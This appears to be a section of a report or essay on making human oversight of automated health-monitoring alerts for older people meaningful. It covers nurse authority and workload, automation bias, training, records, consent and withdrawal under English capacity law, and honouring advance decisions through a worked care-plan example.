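### What makes oversight more than a signature

All these laws leave the service to decide how to make oversight useful in practice. First, a nurse needs the authority to reject an alert without a manager's permission, since otherwise she isn't really deciding. She should be able to cancel an ambulance, delay a change of dose or call a doctor without justifying herself beforehand. A target for how often nurses agree with the software would undermine this authority, even if nobody intended it as pressure.

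A service can check whether its nurses have enough time by dividing its daily nursing hours by its daily alerts and comparing the result with how long a proper check takes. If there isn't enough time, it can reduce the number of alerts, hire more staff or admit that some responses are automatic. Reminding nurses to concentrate won't fix the problem. The EU rules oblige manufacturers to help overseers stay aware of automation bias, but *Automation bias in the AI Act* argues that they do too little about software design and working conditions, which also cause it. A nurse with 30 seconds per alert may understand automation bias and still not have time to check the alert properly.

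The reviewer also needs information that the software lacked or might have misread. This includes the recent readings as well as the score, any gaps in the data, the patient's medicines and care plan, and a working telephone number. She should also know how often the software is wrong about people like this patient. An error rate measured in 65-year-olds would be of little use for a woman of 90 with dementia.

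Training should include both false alarms and problems the software missed, because a nurse who has only seen it succeed won't know what its mistakes look like. The service can then mix a few old cases with known outcomes into the ordinary workload to check whether reviewers still catch errors after six months, when the work has become routine.

Good records protect both patients and reviewers. They should show what was on the screen, which version of the software was running, how long the alert had been waiting, what the nurse decided and why, and what happened to the patient. They should also show how many alerts were in the queue, since this may explain a mistake that otherwise looks careless. In England, the NHS already requires both the maker of a health IT system and the organisation using it to keep a log of possible hazards and appoint a clinician responsible for the system's safety.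 A service could add its automatic rules to that log, with the name of the person who approved each one.

### Agreeing to monitoring, and switching it off

A reviewer's authority comes partly from the patient's agreement, which is hard to settle permanently for people with dementia. Ho (2020), in *Are we ready for artificial intelligence health monitoring in elder care?*, points out that the ability to consent to monitoring, or to withdraw consent, may fade as an illness progresses. The risk that a decline will go unnoticed grows over the same period. A patient may therefore lose the ability to object to the sensors just when her family most wants to keep them.

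In England and Wales, the Mental Capacity Act 2005 requires people to assume that an adult can make a decision unless there is evidence otherwise. Capacity depends on the decision, so a woman who can't manage her money may still understand that a sensor tells her daughter when she gets up at night. If she can't understand this even with help, someone else must decide in her best interests, taking her past and present wishes into account. An attorney she appointed for health and welfare decisions may have the authority to do so. If she keeps pulling off her pendant, that is evidence of what she wants, even if she can't explain why.

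The best time to ask her about monitoring is before she loses the ability to answer. A service could record which sensors she accepts, who may see the data, and what she would want if the sensors later distressed her. It should ask again at set intervals, because few people can predict how they will feel about a bedroom sensor in three years.

Consent also means little if the person can't withdraw it. They should be able to pause the system without calling a company or asking a relative, and the service should explain what will stop working. Turning off a sensor shouldn't be enough to trigger an ambulance. A friendly call the next day would be reasonable, because the person may have unplugged the sensor by mistake, but the service shouldn't call every day to try to change their mind.

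Older people often want control over how they are monitored. Ho cites research in which they wanted to decide what the system shared with relatives and when it monitored them. In another study, the adult children of people who received meals at home were more enthusiastic about monitoring than their parents. Some users may abandon a system that does not account for their priorities, or find ways to trick it.

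Lee, Siewiorek and Bernardino (2023), in *Investigating an Intelligent System to Monitor & Explain Abnormal Activity Patterns*, showed videos of a prototype to five older people and five professional carers. Both groups liked that the older person could answer the system's questions and control what it passed on. The sample was tiny, and nobody had lived with the system. Family carers interviewed earlier in the project stressed dignity. One said that an older parent "isn't a pet that you are just trying to keep alive". Another had a father who hid a fall that left him unable to get up for an hour. Monitoring would have revealed the fall, which is the main argument for monitoring, but it would also have taken away his choice not to tell anyone.

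### When the person doesn't want to go to hospital

Suppose Mrs Pell has decided that she doesn't want to go back to hospital for heart failure. An automatic ambulance call doesn't force her to go, because an adult with capacity can refuse treatment when the crew arrives. But if she is unconscious or confused, the crew will usually treat her unless they know of a valid refusal.

In England and Wales, an advance decision to refuse treatment is legally binding if it is valid and covers the situation. A decision to refuse life-sustaining treatment must be in writing, signed and witnessed, and must state that it applies even if the person's life is at risk. In most US states, ambulance crews follow a medical order signed by a clinician, such as a do-not-resuscitate order, but may not follow a living will alone.

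A living will doesn't help if the people responding can't find it. Brenda Grant, of Warwickshire, had made one because she feared being kept alive after a serious illness. After she had a stroke, a hospital fed her through a tube for 22 months because staff had misplaced the living will among her notes. The hospital paid her family £45,000 in 2017. An automatic system could make this kind of mistake much faster, but it could also prevent it by sending the living will with every alert.

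A plan needs to record which outcomes a person would accept, as well as whether they would go to hospital. Fried and colleagues (2002) asked 226 seriously ill people aged 60 or over about treatments and their possible outcomes. Nearly all would accept a treatment that was easy to bear if it restored their current health. About 74% would refuse the same treatment if it left them alive but severely disabled, and 89% would refuse it if it left them with severe mental impairment. People's choices depend on the expected outcome, which is very different for a broken wrist after a fall than for a third admission for heart failure.

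Mrs Pell's plan could therefore change the service's response to each type of alert:

| Event | Usual response | Response under her plan |
|---|---|---|
| Weight gain or worsening breathlessness | Nurse rings, and may arrange admission | Nurse rings, then arranges treatment at home; hospital only if Mrs Pell asks |
| Fall, and she answers | Operator asks what she needs | Same, with hospital for a suspected fracture if she agrees |
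| Fall, and she doesn't answer | Ambulance and neighbour | Same, but the crew receives her plan |
| Watch detects no pulse | Ambulance, with resuscitation if needed | Ambulance, but the call handler learns at once that she has refused resuscitation |

The rule in the last row still sends an ambulance because about 95% of such alerts would be false under the earlier assumptions, and she might have a different problem she would want treated. A person has to enter these rules with her or her attorney, and a clinician should check that they match her legal documents. Software shouldn't infer them from a remark in her notes that she hates hospitals.

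What Mrs Pell says on the day matters more than her plan. If she is frightened and asks for an ambulance, the operator should send one, even if she signed a form last year saying she wouldn't want it. If the system can't open the plan, or the plan doesn't fit the situation, help should come as usual, since a crew can be turned away at the door. The service should also review the plan with her after any hospital stay, when she will better understand what she is agreeing to.
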